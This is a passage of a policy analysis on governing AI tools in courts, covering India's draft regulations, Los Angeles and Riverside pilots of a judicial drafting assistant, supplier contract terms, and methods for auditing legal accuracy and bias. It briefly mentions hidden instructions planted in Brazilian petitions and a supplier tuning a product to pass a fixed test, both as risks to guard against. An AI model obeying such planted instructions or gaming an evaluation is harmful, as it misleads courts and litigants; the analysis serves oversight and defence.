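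The suspension term covers breaches of contract, but a search tool can return a false precedent even if its supplier has not breached the contract. Indemnity helps pay for the harm but doesn't help a court find the fault. The industry body DSCI wants the regulation clarified so that indemnity does not replace suppliers' accountability for defects in their systems.

Some suppliers may decline these terms. In *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, Reddy (2026) of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, supports most of the safeguards but worries about the ban on retraining without approval. He also worries about a separate rule that the court must own any tool developed with its data or resources, or hold a permanent free licence to it. He fears that capable companies will stay away and leave courts dependent on in-house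 skills they lack. He proposes that the public own tools built mainly on court data, while suppliers keep their general-purpose models and license them to courts. This division seems sensible because a court that owns the application can move it to another model if the first one proves faulty.

As a procurement checklist, regulation 46(4) covers more than the European model clauses, particularly on hosting, indemnity and retraining. A court using it would still need to add terms on what the log must contain and how long to keep it, advance notice of model changes, a right to suspend the tool on reasonable suspicion, and payment while the tool is off.

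### Audits that stay in the building

Regulation 38 requires a technical, legal and ethical audit of every court AI tool at least once a year. The audits must be "in-house", and no one may share source code, algorithms, datasets or other architectural information with a third party for an audit outside court premises. Reddy reads this as an absolute bar on external audit. The wording might still allow a court to have an outside expert examine the tool on court premises, but a cautious official would probably not risk it.

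The rule has a reasonable purpose, because keeping audits inside the judiciary reduces several risks. The logs an auditor reads may hold sealed exhibits and judges' prompts. An outside firm may also work for the government or for companies with cases before the court. Someone who has studied the code could use that knowledge to write hidden instructions like those Brazilian courts found in petitions.

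The main objection is that the judiciary would be auditing itself. Mishra and colleagues point out that two committees of the Apex Body would "innovate, develop and deploy" tools to assist adjudication, while the same hierarchy approves and audits tools. The Secretariat has a similar conflict of interest. It can approve some administrative tools on its own authority, and can certify others as reliable enough that staff need not check each output. If one of those tools fails an audit, the Secretariat has to report its own mistake.

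Several submissions propose outside auditors who are bound to secrecy. Reddy would give them security clearance and, where necessary, have them work in the isolated testing environment that the draft provides for. National Law University, Jodhpur suggests having a panel of vetted firms, like the one India's public auditor keeps, test how a tool behaves while access to source code stays restricted. TaxGuru reports that the Chartered Accountants Association of Surat also wants independent but confidential audits.

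Jodhpur's proposal answers most of the confidentiality argument. An outside auditor could test a summarising tool for caste bias using invented case files that differ only in the claimant's name, as in the Brazilian compensation example. The Secretariat could keep the investigations that require real prompts, and publish the outside auditor's findings alongside its own.

The in-house rule is also hard to apply to software that runs elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues observe that most AI systems rely on cloud or third-party hosting, so there may be little on court premises to inspect. The hosting term would solve this for tools that handle sensitive data, if suppliers accept it. For other tools, the Secretariat could send test questions to a remotely hosted model but could not examine the model itself.

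A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. National Law University, Jodhpur calls the annual cycle "meaningless" for cloud models that their owners update weekly. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights organisation, also criticises the lack of any required review of updates. The university proposes that any material update should cancel a tool's approval until the Secretariat has reassessed it by an expedited procedure. But that procedure may take up to thirty days, so a tool with weekly updates would never regain its approval. A contract could instead require the supplier to keep the audited version running and give the court time to test its replacement.

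Jodhpur also points out that one model may support a dozen court tools, and recommends assessing the model nationally and each application separately. Otherwise, several High Courts could each spend months assessing the same model, or all assume that another had checked it.

### What the Secretariat would need

A district judge, or an officer of that rank, would head each Secretariat. The draft leaves the number of staff to the AI Committee but gives them a long list of tasks. Besides the audits, they would:

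- review every existing tool within a year;
- supervise testing before new tools enter use;
- maintain the incident database and handle fault reports;
- decide when to test the manual fallback, and activate it when a tool fails;
- develop training for judges, advocates and court staff.

If a High Court has twelve tools and three people need four weeks to audit each one, the yearly audits alone would take 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time posts. That excludes the time needed to investigate faults and to carry out the separate cybersecurity audit that every tool needs each year.

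The Secretariat would need an engineer who can examine a supplier's software and settings, a data scientist who can design tests and measure error rates, a security specialist, and lawyers who can judge whether an answer is legally right. For translation tools, it would also need people who read both languages well. The Chief Justice said in his October speech that SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation tool, had produced more than 83,000 published translations in 18 languages by last year. Mishra and colleagues found no published assessment of the error rates of SUVAS or the judiciary's other tools. The one-year review of existing tools wouldn't measure those rates, since it covers compliance with the regulations and not results.

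High Courts could share some of this work, because the draft already requires them to exchange findings about incidents. A joint team that tested common tools would need fewer specialists than separate teams in each court would. It would also be more independent of the judges who chose a product.

### From a fault report to manual work

Under Regulation 39, the officer who supervises a High Court's AI tool must immediately report to the Secretariat any error with potential legal consequences, such as a search tool returning invented precedents. The Secretariat must begin remedial measures "without delay", tell the AI Committee and record the incident. It must also send its findings to the other High Courts and the Apex Body, which could help another court catch the same fault before it affects an order.

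The draft doesn't settle whether the Secretariat may switch the tool off itself. Regulation 21, on prohibited uses of AI, gives the AI Committee an express power of suspension, but only after "due enquiry", and the committee may meet as rarely as every three months. But regulation 42 requires the Secretariat to notify the committee within 24 hours when a tool fails or is suspended. This suggests that someone else can order a suspension, since the committee would hardly need notice of its own decision. A tool that produces false precedents could stay in use for weeks while a court works out who may suspend it.

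The draft regulations may deal with prohibited tools more slowly than with faulty ones. If a court discovered that a clerk was using a risk score to assess bail, the matter would go to the AI Committee for enquiry. The use would remain unlawful, but regulation 21 does not require anyone to disable the tool during the enquiry. Mishra and colleagues note that it also does not specify who must report the violation. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes automatic suspension during the enquiry, and an emergency power for the Apex Body to suspend any tool that seriously threatens judicial integrity, data security or fundamental rights.

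The draft's best provision on suspension is its fallback procedure. Each High Court must have a protocol for keeping essential work going by manual or other means, and must test it periodically. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Brazil's resolution requires this. The Secretariat activates the protocol when a tool fails or is suspended. Judges would then know how to continue, but the court would still need enough staff to do the work by hand. The duty applies only to High Courts, not to the Supreme Court, which has its own AI tools.

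The 24-hour notice goes to the committee, not to judges or litigants. No provision requires the court to search for orders that already contain a false precedent. A party harmed by such an order could appeal in the ordinary way, but regulation 52's special grievance procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses. Complaints under it go to the court that used the tool. Jodhpur wants the procedure to cover any breach of the regulations, and wants a higher court to hear complaints about a court's own AI.

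### Whether a judge can safely disagree

Regulation 40 gives the officer responsible for supervising a tool "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" its output. That officer may be a judge or a member of court staff. A judge who uses the tool without supervising it must rely on more general provisions, which make outputs advisory and reserve questions of law and fact to judicial officers. Together, these provisions give judges a clear right to override the tool.

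The draft does not expressly protect judges from adverse consequences, such as a worse appraisal or disciplinary proceedings, for departing from a tool's output. It also lacks a rule like CEPEJ's that judges need not specifically justify a departure. Mishra and colleagues ask the committee to add one. They also want litigants to learn whether the judge followed the tool. This would help a party decide whether to appeal, but it would also expose judges to public blame for departing from an output that later looked right.

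Regulation 8 makes the officer who made an AI-assisted decision solely accountable for it, and the officer can't use a hallucination or an opaque system as an excuse. This removes one incentive to follow the tool. The Supreme Court had already taken a similar position when a trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented. It called this "misconduct" and not an error of decision-making, according to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*.

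A judge who must answer for every error needs time to check the output, but the draft doesn't provide any. It lets the officer skip verification by giving written reasons. Jodhpur would allow this only for clerical tasks done with certified tools. DSCI suggests a documented checking procedure, so that judges would know what counts as reasonable care. A judge who had followed it would have some defence if an error still got through.

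Regulation 20 bans the use of AI for surveillance or continuous monitoring of judicial officers, unless a law specifically authorises it. This gives judges some protection, but the ban covers only monitoring by AI, so a court administrator could still count overrides in a spreadsheet. Regulation 19 permits AI tools for "court performance assessment". Mishra and colleagues want to limit this to institutional matters such as backlogs and ban the use of AI to assess individual judges.

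Reddy recommends logging how often users accept or override outputs and reviewing the rates in the yearly audit. An officer who never overrides a tool may be approving its outputs unread, and the log would help an auditor notice. But under the draft, audit reports go to the AI Committee of the High Court, and High Courts also control the district judiciary. District judges could reasonably fear that their override rates would affect their careers, as the Chinese systems discussed below illustrate. The Secretariat could publish rates for each tool and keep judges' names out of the reports.

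### The presumption in favour of AI and the power to waive rules

Regulation 16 requires courts to actively look for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Anyone who restricts a tool must give written reasons and limit the restriction to what the concern behind it requires. Reddy welcomes this approach because failing to adopt useful tools also does harm, especially in a court system with a large backlog. Mishra and colleagues reply that it reverses the burden of justification, since those who introduce an imperfectly understood tool should have to defend it.

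The presumption is easier to defend for a scheduling tool than for one that summarises evidence. It also makes suspension difficult in the first days after a fault, when nobody knows the fault's cause or extent and so cannot show that switching off the whole tool is no wider than necessary. An exception for temporary suspensions would solve this without weakening the general encouragement to use AI. The duty to give reasons is useful in itself, since other courts could learn from those reasons.

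Under regulation 56, a Chief Justice may relax or modify most provisions for a particular court, tool or set of circumstances. The Chief Justice must record reasons and respect the draft's general principles, but need only inform the Apex Body within two weeks after the change. A Chief Justice could use this power to allow a useful product whose supplier can't document its training data, but could also use it to lengthen the audit interval or weaken the contract terms or the fallback duty. The draft doesn't require the court to publish the waiver. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes requiring a Chief Justice to consult the Apex Body before relaxing any rule on high-risk tools or fundamental rights.

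No one can waive the prohibitions in regulation 20, which include the ban on risk scores for bail, reoffending and credibility, so a tool like COMPAS would remain unlawful even if a Chief Justice wanted it. Mishra and colleagues warn that the ban on predicting the outcome of disputes lacks this protection because it appears in regulation 16. It still has some protection, because a waiver must not violate the general principles, which include regulation 16.

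Another prohibition may be too strict to apply as written. Regulation 20 bars any unexplainable system from court processes that may materially affect a party's rights. A system is explainable only if it can give an understandable account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output. Language models can write such an account, but it is not reliable. Regulation 19 nevertheless permits AI for legal research and summaries, and regulation 7 restricts but does not ban opaque systems in high-risk applications. No Chief Justice could waive the prohibition, so courts would have to ignore it or interpret it loosely.

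The High Court of Kerala adopted a more cautious policy in July 2025, which covers only the district courts under its control. According to National Law University, Jodhpur, the policy allows AI to assist with administration and research but not to make decisions, and judges must always review the AI's work. Mondaq adds that the policy prohibits the use of generative AI to draft judgments, requires a person to countersign every AI output and restricts where data may be kept. The national draft doesn't ban using AI to draft judgments, but it doesn't list this as a permitted use either, so a court would need specific written approval.

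## United States: contracts for AI drafting assistants in Los Angeles and Riverside

Kerala's policy keeps generative AI out of judgments, but the Los Angeles County Superior Court is paying to test how well AI can draft them. In February 2026 it gave six civil judges access to Learned Hand, a drafting assistant from a company of the same name. The superior court in Riverside County signed its own agreement that month. No statute like the EU's AI Act governs either trial, so what each court can see, investigate and stop depends mostly on its contract and the California judiciary's rules.

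### What the tool produces

A judge or a research attorney (a court staff lawyer who prepares cases for judges) uploads the documents in a case. The software organises them, researches the law and returns a summary, a memo or a draft ruling suited to the type of motion. It can also work from samples of a judge's writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single draft may therefore depend on the vendor and three other companies.

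The tool links its outputs to the documents behind them, and a feature called Deep Verify checks each sentence of a draft order against its sources. If a precedent is invented, a judge who clicks on its link should find no document. The links are less useful for detecting omissions, such as a case the tool never found or an argument its summary left out.

The Los Angeles contract costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. The judges in the trial mainly use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help with tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. These judges are a tiny part of a court with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year, according to Learned Hand. Riverside pays $10,000, and seven civil and probate attorneys there use the tool, mostly to draft research memos. The Riverside court's chief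 executive, Jason Galkin, told LAist that the attorneys do not use it for tentative rulings.

In Riverside, the attorney is best placed to override an output. The judge reads a memo that the attorney has already reviewed, and may not know which paragraphs came from the software. The judge therefore has less reason to look for errors the attorney missed than with a draft labelled as AI output. Labelling each memo would easily fix this.

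### Decided motions or live cases

The Los Angeles court has described its test of the tool in two ways. In March its chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit the tool's drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings, which suggests that the drafts could be used in pending cases. In May a spokesperson told the news outlet CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, separately from pending cases, and that it was months or even years from implementing such a tool. The contract allows tests on pending cases. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts both refused to say whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases.

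Both descriptions could be accurate. The court may have narrowed the trial after March, or the editing rule may have been meant for a later stage. Decided motions are also safer to test on, since evaluators can compare the draft with the real ruling and an error harms nobody. But the public has only the court's statement that the trial is limited to decided motions. A log could show whether this is true, because any request made before the judge ruled must have concerned an undecided motion.

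Litigants are unlikely to find out in any other way. Both courts' AI policies require disclosure only when a document is written entirely with generative AI. If judges edit every draft, as the March account says they must, they may never have to disclose one. The Los Angeles court's executive officer, David Slayton, told the Los Angeles Times that state rules require judges to consider disclosure but that no rule forces them to disclose. Brazil also leaves disclosure to the judge, but it requires the court's system to record the use of AI.

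### The dispute over criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, the plan covers motions to suppress evidence and motions by convicted people to reopen their cases. District Attorney Nathan Hochman called the tool's use in criminal cases his greatest concern. He accepts AI for repetitive civil work, but fears that an error in a criminal case could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty person go.

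A more contentious use came up at a luncheon in March, where two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act. The Act lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were affected by racial bias. According to one judge who was there, the tool could draft a tentative decision on whether a prisoner's petition should proceed. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in such cases, said that assessing the racial meanings of words in these cases was far beyond AI's abilities.

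Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive, denied that the court had any such plans. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. Klapper had mentioned the Act in emails to Riverside as one example of burdensome work that the tool might take on (LAist). He told reporters that a tool for these petitions would have to be tested for bias and developed jointly with the court.

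A court may sensibly negotiate options it never uses, but once the contract permits a use, the remaining safeguard is the court's own evaluation. Los Angeles reviews the tool every quarter and says it applies the standards it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. It has not published a pass mark or an error rate that would stop the expansion. Riverside has no criteria for expansion. Galkin says this is because the court doesn't yet know whether it wants to expand.

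Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, learned only recently that the tool might move beyond civil cases. She said that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Those limits needn't stop judges from telling the administration before negotiations which records they want and who should be able to switch the tool off.

In arguing for the tool, Klapper says that hiring can't keep up with the growth in filings, some of it from people who use chatbots to sue without a lawyer. He also says that a machine's advantage over humans is that people can test it for bias. This is a good argument if someone outside the company runs the tests and publishes the results. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but as of May it had not published any results.

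Critics also worry that a judge who reads a draft first will start from its conclusion, even if the judge doesn't adopt it. Hochman acknowledges that a human clerk's draft has the same effect. But a tool with a consistent leaning could influence every judge who uses it, whereas a clerk influences one.

### The supplier's standard terms

Neither court's full contract appears to be public, and press reports do not give the terms on logs, audit, suspension, liability or exit. A reseller has published Learned Hand's standard user agreement (2025), which shows roughly the terms a court gets if it does not negotiate. Los Angeles and Riverside may have agreed to different terms.

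The standard agreement gives the customer no right to conduct audits or see logs. It also forbids the customer from running security tests or trying to discover the product's underlying algorithms. A court could still submit pairs of invented case files and compare the results, as in the Brazilian example, but the supplier might object if the court tried to work out why the results differed. The agreement treats non-public information about the product as confidential, which could make it hard to publish an auditor's findings.

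Only the supplier has an express power to suspend access. It can do so if a customer doesn't pay, breaks certain restrictions or uses the product in a way that harms the supplier or others. A court can stop using the tool, but fees are generally non-refundable. The court can terminate the agreement if the supplier doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days. An invented precedent probably isn't a breach, since the agreement warns that AI-generated information may be wrong and disclaims any guarantee that the product is free of errors.

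Liability is capped at the fees for the previous twelve months. On these terms, Riverside could recover no more than about $10,000, however many orders it had to reopen. The supplier indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims.

Several of the data terms are a poor fit for courts:

- The supplier may use customer content to train AI models, including third-party components, after aggregating it and making reasonable efforts to remove identities.
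- Customers may not upload certain medical information, bank account numbers or social security numbers without specific authorisation, though an ordinary personal injury or divorce file may contain all of them.
- When the agreement ends, the customer loses access. The supplier will delete customer content within 60 days if asked, but nothing requires it to export anything first.
- "Customer content" means material that the customer submits. It isn't clear that this includes the drafts that the tool returns.

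The agreement also passes to any buyer of the company, on notice but without the customer's consent. Around the start of October 2026, Law360 Pulse's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reported that Clio had announced its purchase of Learned Hand. Clio's main customers are law firms, some of which will appear before judges who use Learned Hand. A court therefore needs a right to end the contract after a takeover, and a ban on sharing its data with the new owner's other businesses.

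To change these terms, a court needs a contract that both sides have signed. The agreement expressly excludes any terms the court attaches to a purchase order.

### What California requires and what it recommends

The Judicial Council of California makes rules for the state's courts. Its rule 10.430, which took effect on 1 September 2025, required any court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December. Such a policy governs the court and its staff but gives the court no rights against a supplier.

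State law requires courts to follow the Judicial Branch Contracting Manual, which covers purchasing. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Administration* (2025) proposed adding a section 2.4 on generative AI to the manual, to take effect on 1 January 2026, a month before Riverside signed its contract. The council's sample contract clauses now refer courts to that section.

Most of section 2.4, as proposed, uses the word "should". Before buying generative AI, a court should have its chief executive or chief information officer assess the risks and then confirm in writing that the purchase may proceed. The court should also assess privacy, keep an inventory of high-risk uses and include AI clauses in the contract "when appropriate and feasible". A court that skipped the risk assessment would depart from the manual's advice but might not break a rule.

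A few of the manual's duties are binding. If the information officer's department both wants the product and handles the purchase, a neutral person must carry out or validate the risk assessment. Courts must also monitor and validate what the supplier delivers, checking for errors, invented content, bias and decisions that need human action. The monitoring duty is the most useful because it continues after the purchase, but the manual doesn't require the records a court would need to monitor well. Without a log, staff can check the citations in a sample of drafts, but they can't trace a recurring error to a particular model version.

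The Judicial Council of California's *GenAI Contract Provisions* offers optional contract language, with a basic set of clauses and an appendix for higher-risk projects, which courts should consider case by case. A tool that drafts rulings ought to qualify for the appendix, though no rule requires this.

| Matter | Learned Hand's standard terms | California's sample clauses | What a court would still need to add |
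|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | No right of access | Reasonable access to security logs (appendix) | Prompts, sources, model versions and edits |
| Audit | None | Audit of output and training data quality at any time, with reasonable notice (appendix) | Cooperation from model suppliers |
| Suspension | Supplier may suspend the customer | Court may order the supplier to stop providing AI it had not reported | A right to stop reported AI on suspicion of a fault, without paying |
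| Liability | Capped at twelve months' fees | Supplier liable for hallucinations that harm an output or deliverable | Cover for real cases that the tool misreads, and a higher cap |
| Training on court data | Allowed after aggregation and efforts to remove identities | Banned for non-public data without written authorisation | The same ban for model suppliers |
| Exit | Deletion on request | Court owns its prompts and the resulting outputs (appendix) | Export of the full log before deletion |

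The audit clause improves on the European model clauses, which generally limit a buyer to one audit a year. California courts could start an audit as soon as they found a false precedent. The liability clause defines a hallucination as false or misleading output that is "not based on real or existing data". A supplier could argue that this definition does not cover a wrong description of a real judgment, which may be harder for a judge to spot than an invented judgment.

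The stop clause applies to AI that the supplier failed to report, so a court that knowingly buys a drafting assistant can't use the clause to stop it for ordinary faults. Some California courts have a wider power in their general terms. The San Bernardino Superior Court's *RFP 25-15 Jury Management System* lets the court order a contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work at any time, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *General Terms and Conditions and Definitions* has a similar clause for IT services. A court that uses such a clause for subscription software should add that fees also stop when the court stops the software.

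None of these rules or sample clauses requires an audit log of individual uses, and the right to investigate is only a recommended contract term. They also don't specify who may suspend a faulty tool or how the court should work without it. These gaps matter little during a small pilot, because judges still have research attorneys who can do the work by hand. They would matter more if the Los Angeles court, which is already short of staff, came to depend on the tool.

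The rules also give little protection to a judge who rejects a draft. California trial judges stand for election, so they may worry more about public blame than about an appraisal by the court. If a judge frees someone after rejecting a draft that recommended against release, and the draft becomes public, opponents could use it against the judge in the next election campaign.

### What an audit of the supplier can miss

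Suppose a drafting assistant uses one company's model to research, a second company's to write and a third's to check the draft. In March it cites a case that doesn't exist, the checking model misses the error, and a judge signs the order. In May the second company retires its model and the supplier switches to a newer one. An appellant finds the false citation in August.

The court uses its audit right to send an auditor to the supplier. If the supplier saved each exchange between its software and the three models, the auditor can see whether the false case came from the research or appeared during writing. If it saved only the final draft, the auditor has to ask the model companies, with which the court has no contract.

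Suppliers may have nothing to hand over to an investigator. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's zero data retention option means it does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Suppliers have a good reason to choose this option, since IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, calls zero retention the ideal setting for lawyers' data. IARDC also points out that when a product is built on another company's model, the company behind the product controls the setting, not the user (IARDC). A court's privacy adviser could therefore ask for a setting that leaves an investigator without evidence unless someone else keeps a log.

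The auditor can't rerun the March request either, because the company has retired the model. The new model might answer correctly, but a correct answer wouldn't show how many other orders the old model affected between March and May.

### Four terms for the supply chain

A flow-down clause would let the supplier send court data only to model suppliers that have accepted the court's main conditions in writing. Those model suppliers would have to identify the exact model version that produced each answer, not train on the data, warn of changes and respond when the court investigates a fault. The court should also be able to enforce these promises itself, because the supplier may not want to enforce them against a company whose model it needs.

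A large model company is unlikely to rewrite its terms for a $10,000 trial, so courts would do better to negotiate together. Learned Hand's *Join us in Empowering the Judiciary* lists the product under a multi-state purchasing contract that covers California and 14 other states, which may give them a way to do so. If the model company still won't change its terms, the supplier can save every exchange itself and accept liability for the model's errors as if they were its own. But the supplier can't explain a fault inside another company's model, so a court may have to insist on a different model for the most sensitive work.

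Version pinning limits the supplier to the model versions listed in the contract. Model companies commonly sell dated versions that don't change until the company retires them. The list should also cover the supplier's own hidden instructions and search settings. The court then knows which configuration was used for orders in a given period, so if it finds a fault, it knows which orders to search. Pinning also delays improvements, and it can't keep a version running after its owner withdraws it.

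The court therefore also needs notice of changes. The manual tells courts to watch for modifications to previously reported AI, but the sample clauses don't clearly require suppliers to announce them. A contract could require 60 days' notice of a planned change and immediate notice of an urgent security fix. During the 60 days, the court could run the old and new versions on the same motions and compare the drafts. If Los Angeles is testing on decided motions, it could reuse those. If the new version does worse, the court should be free to refuse the change and end the contract without penalty.

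Notice should also cover data retention. In June 2026 some businesses with zero-retention contracts had to accept retention to use Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. If a court's supplier switched to such a model without telling the court, another company could begin storing sealed documents that the court believed nobody kept.

Finally, the contract should require the supplier to export the logs when the service ends, in a format that other software can read. The export should include prompts, sources, outputs, edits and version records, and the supplier should delete its copy only after the court confirms that the export works. California's ownership clause gives a court a strong claim to its prompts and outputs, but it sets no deadline or format for handing them over and doesn't mention version records. Monthly exports would be safer than a single one at the end, because a supplier that has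 gone bankrupt or been sold may be slow to help a departing customer.

### Two federal orders drafted outside any contract

These terms protect a court only when its staff use the tool it bought. Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, the federal judges whom Senator Grassley questioned, had no contract covering the chatbots used in preparing the orders they withdrew in July 2025. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy. Both judges had to find out from their staff what had happened, and the public learned the details only when the judges' replies to Grassley came out in October.

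Their accounts of what happened may well be complete, but nobody outside chambers appears to have checked them against the prompts. The chatbots may have kept a chat history, but a court has no contractual right to records in an employee's or intern's private account. In Los Angeles, staff use the tool through the court's subscription, so the court can at least negotiate for those records.

Both judges changed their procedures. Wingate wrote that a second law clerk would review every draft and that staff would attach printed copies of the cases cited. Neals put in writing the ban on generative AI that he had previously given staff only verbally. At the end of July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts had sent federal courts interim guidance that permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it.

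Attaching the cases is an easy and effective check, because nobody can attach a judgment that doesn't exist. It catches false citations whether they come from a chatbot, a lawyer's brief or a typing error. But none of these measures creates a record of AI use, so an intern who ignored the written ban could leave as little trace as the last one did.

Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, considers judges' current AI options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most capable models. Staff would then have less reason to use private accounts, and the judiciary could keep the logs itself. Outside companies would still supply the models, so the judiciary would need to negotiate directly with them for version pinning and notice of changes.

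## Testing whether a tool gets the law right

A judiciary that built the testing environment Martin proposes would still need people who can judge whether a tool's answers are legally correct. An engineer can confirm that a draft links to a real judgment, but a lawyer has to check whether the draft misstates the judgment or a higher court has since overruled it. The court also needs to know whether the tool treats like cases alike, which requires comparing drafts from several cases.

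### What a reviewer looks for

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in US court filings into five kinds: those that cite a case that doesn't exist, attach one case's name to another case's reference, give the wrong page, misquote the judgment, or cite a real case for something it doesn't support.

Unsupported claims can be hard to spot. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from a LexisNexis research tool that presented the rule in a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* A clerk who checked only that *Lopez* existed would have missed the error.

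The same researchers noticed that a Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected the software was removing citations to cases flagged with a warning, which would leave readers with no source to check for the claims most likely to be false. Reviewers therefore need to check sentences without citations too.

A real and accurately described case may still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that reviewers should also check whether the source fits the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings. For example, a trial court's ruling from another state might not bind the judge who reads the draft. To find what the tool left out, reviewers have to research the question themselves before reading its answer.

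### Blind review of sampled outputs

A blind review could work like this:

1. The court draws outputs at random from its log. If judges chose the examples, they would probably send the memorable ones.
2. Someone outside the review removes the names of the judge and the product, and mixes in memos that research attorneys wrote without AI.
3. Two lawyers mark each text separately against written criteria, and a third settles disagreements.
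4. The court records each error by kind, and by whether it could have changed the outcome.

The court can compare the tool's error rate with that of memos written by its research attorneys. If the attorneys misdescribe a precedent in 3% of memos, a tool that does so in 2% may be an improvement.

Precise criteria make the marking more reliable. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person re-mark 48 answers using only the written instructions, and the new marks matched the originals 85% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three human reviewers barely agreed on how comprehensive an analysis was. Their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

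That experiment also tested whether AI could do the marking. Three models' scores agreed more closely than the people's did (0.41), but correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The people's own disagreement may partly explain the weak correlation. Even so, a court that used one model to mark another's work could mistake the models' shared tendencies for accuracy.

Software is more useful for narrow checks. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them. The best agent, based on GPT-5, found 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its published scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the test, which had them in half of the excerpts. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) also finds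 that the coverage of a checker's database determines the error rate it reports. Courts could use these programs to choose which citations a lawyer reads first.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a tool makes a legal error in 2% of its outputs. Each output has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* independent outputs are all sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the court has to bring that figure down to 5% or less:

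n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The court therefore needs 149 outputs. The table below gives the number for other error rates, and the working time if two reviewers each spend half an hour on every output.

| True error rate | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Reviewers' time, in 35-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 149 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 299 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 17 |
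| 0.1% | 2,995 | 86 |

A court can't tell from one error how common errors are. One error in 149 outputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to nearly 4%.

If a court finds no errors in a sample of a tool's outputs, it can still estimate an upper limit on the tool's error rate. With a true error rate of about 1%, a sample of 300 outputs would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of outputs.

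The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss one in five, the court needs 186 outputs instead of 149. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. If forty of them come from one judge's template and repeat the same false precedent, the court learns little more from them than from a single output.

Even a sample of 300 drafts with no errors provides little evidence about rare case types. If 2% of a court's drafts concern guardianship, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six are sound, the upper bound on the error rate for guardianship drafts is still 39%. The tool could be getting more than a third of them wrong while adding only 0.8 percentage points to its overall error rate. A case type that accounts for one draft in 200 has a 22% chance of not appearing in the sample.

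A court can deal with this by sampling each important case type separately. But if it handles only 40 guardianship matters a year, it can review every one, find no errors and still have an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate in future cases. To lower that bound, it would need to borrow files from other courts or invent some.

### Paired cases

A court can test whether a tool reacts to something the law treats as irrelevant, such as the claimant's address in the Brazilian compensation example. The court prepares many pairs of files that are identical except for that detail, runs both files in each pair through the tool and compares the results.

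The court should also run some identical files twice, to see how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose it tests the compensation tool on 200 pairs of files that differ only in the address, and the suggested sums differ in 24 pairs. If those differences were random, about half would favour each address. If 19 of the 24 are lower for the poor district, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random differences would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one test in 150.

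Some pairs should differ in a fact that does matter, such as the severity of the injury. Otherwise, a tool that suggested the same sum to everyone would pass.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models in this way, using Chinese judgments. With the models' randomness set to zero, changing a single label altered the result more than 15% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 models showed significant unfairness. The biases tended to resemble those earlier studies had found in real courts, where defendants registered as rural residents are likely to receive harsher treatment. A model may have learned such patterns from past judgments, so a court can't assume that its own old decisions are a fair standard.

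*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a completely different interpretation of a legal text, so courts should test several phrasings that judges might use. They could also vary how well the parties argue, because a litigant without a lawyer shouldn't lose for writing less polished arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) did this by having 20 model set-ups act as judge while other models of varying ability argued before them.

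### Reruns after a model or statute changes

A court can keep a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and run it again whenever the supplier changes the model. It should compare the results question by question, because the total score can stay the same while the errors move from contract cases to custody cases. The supplier shouldn't see the questions, because it could tune the product to pass.

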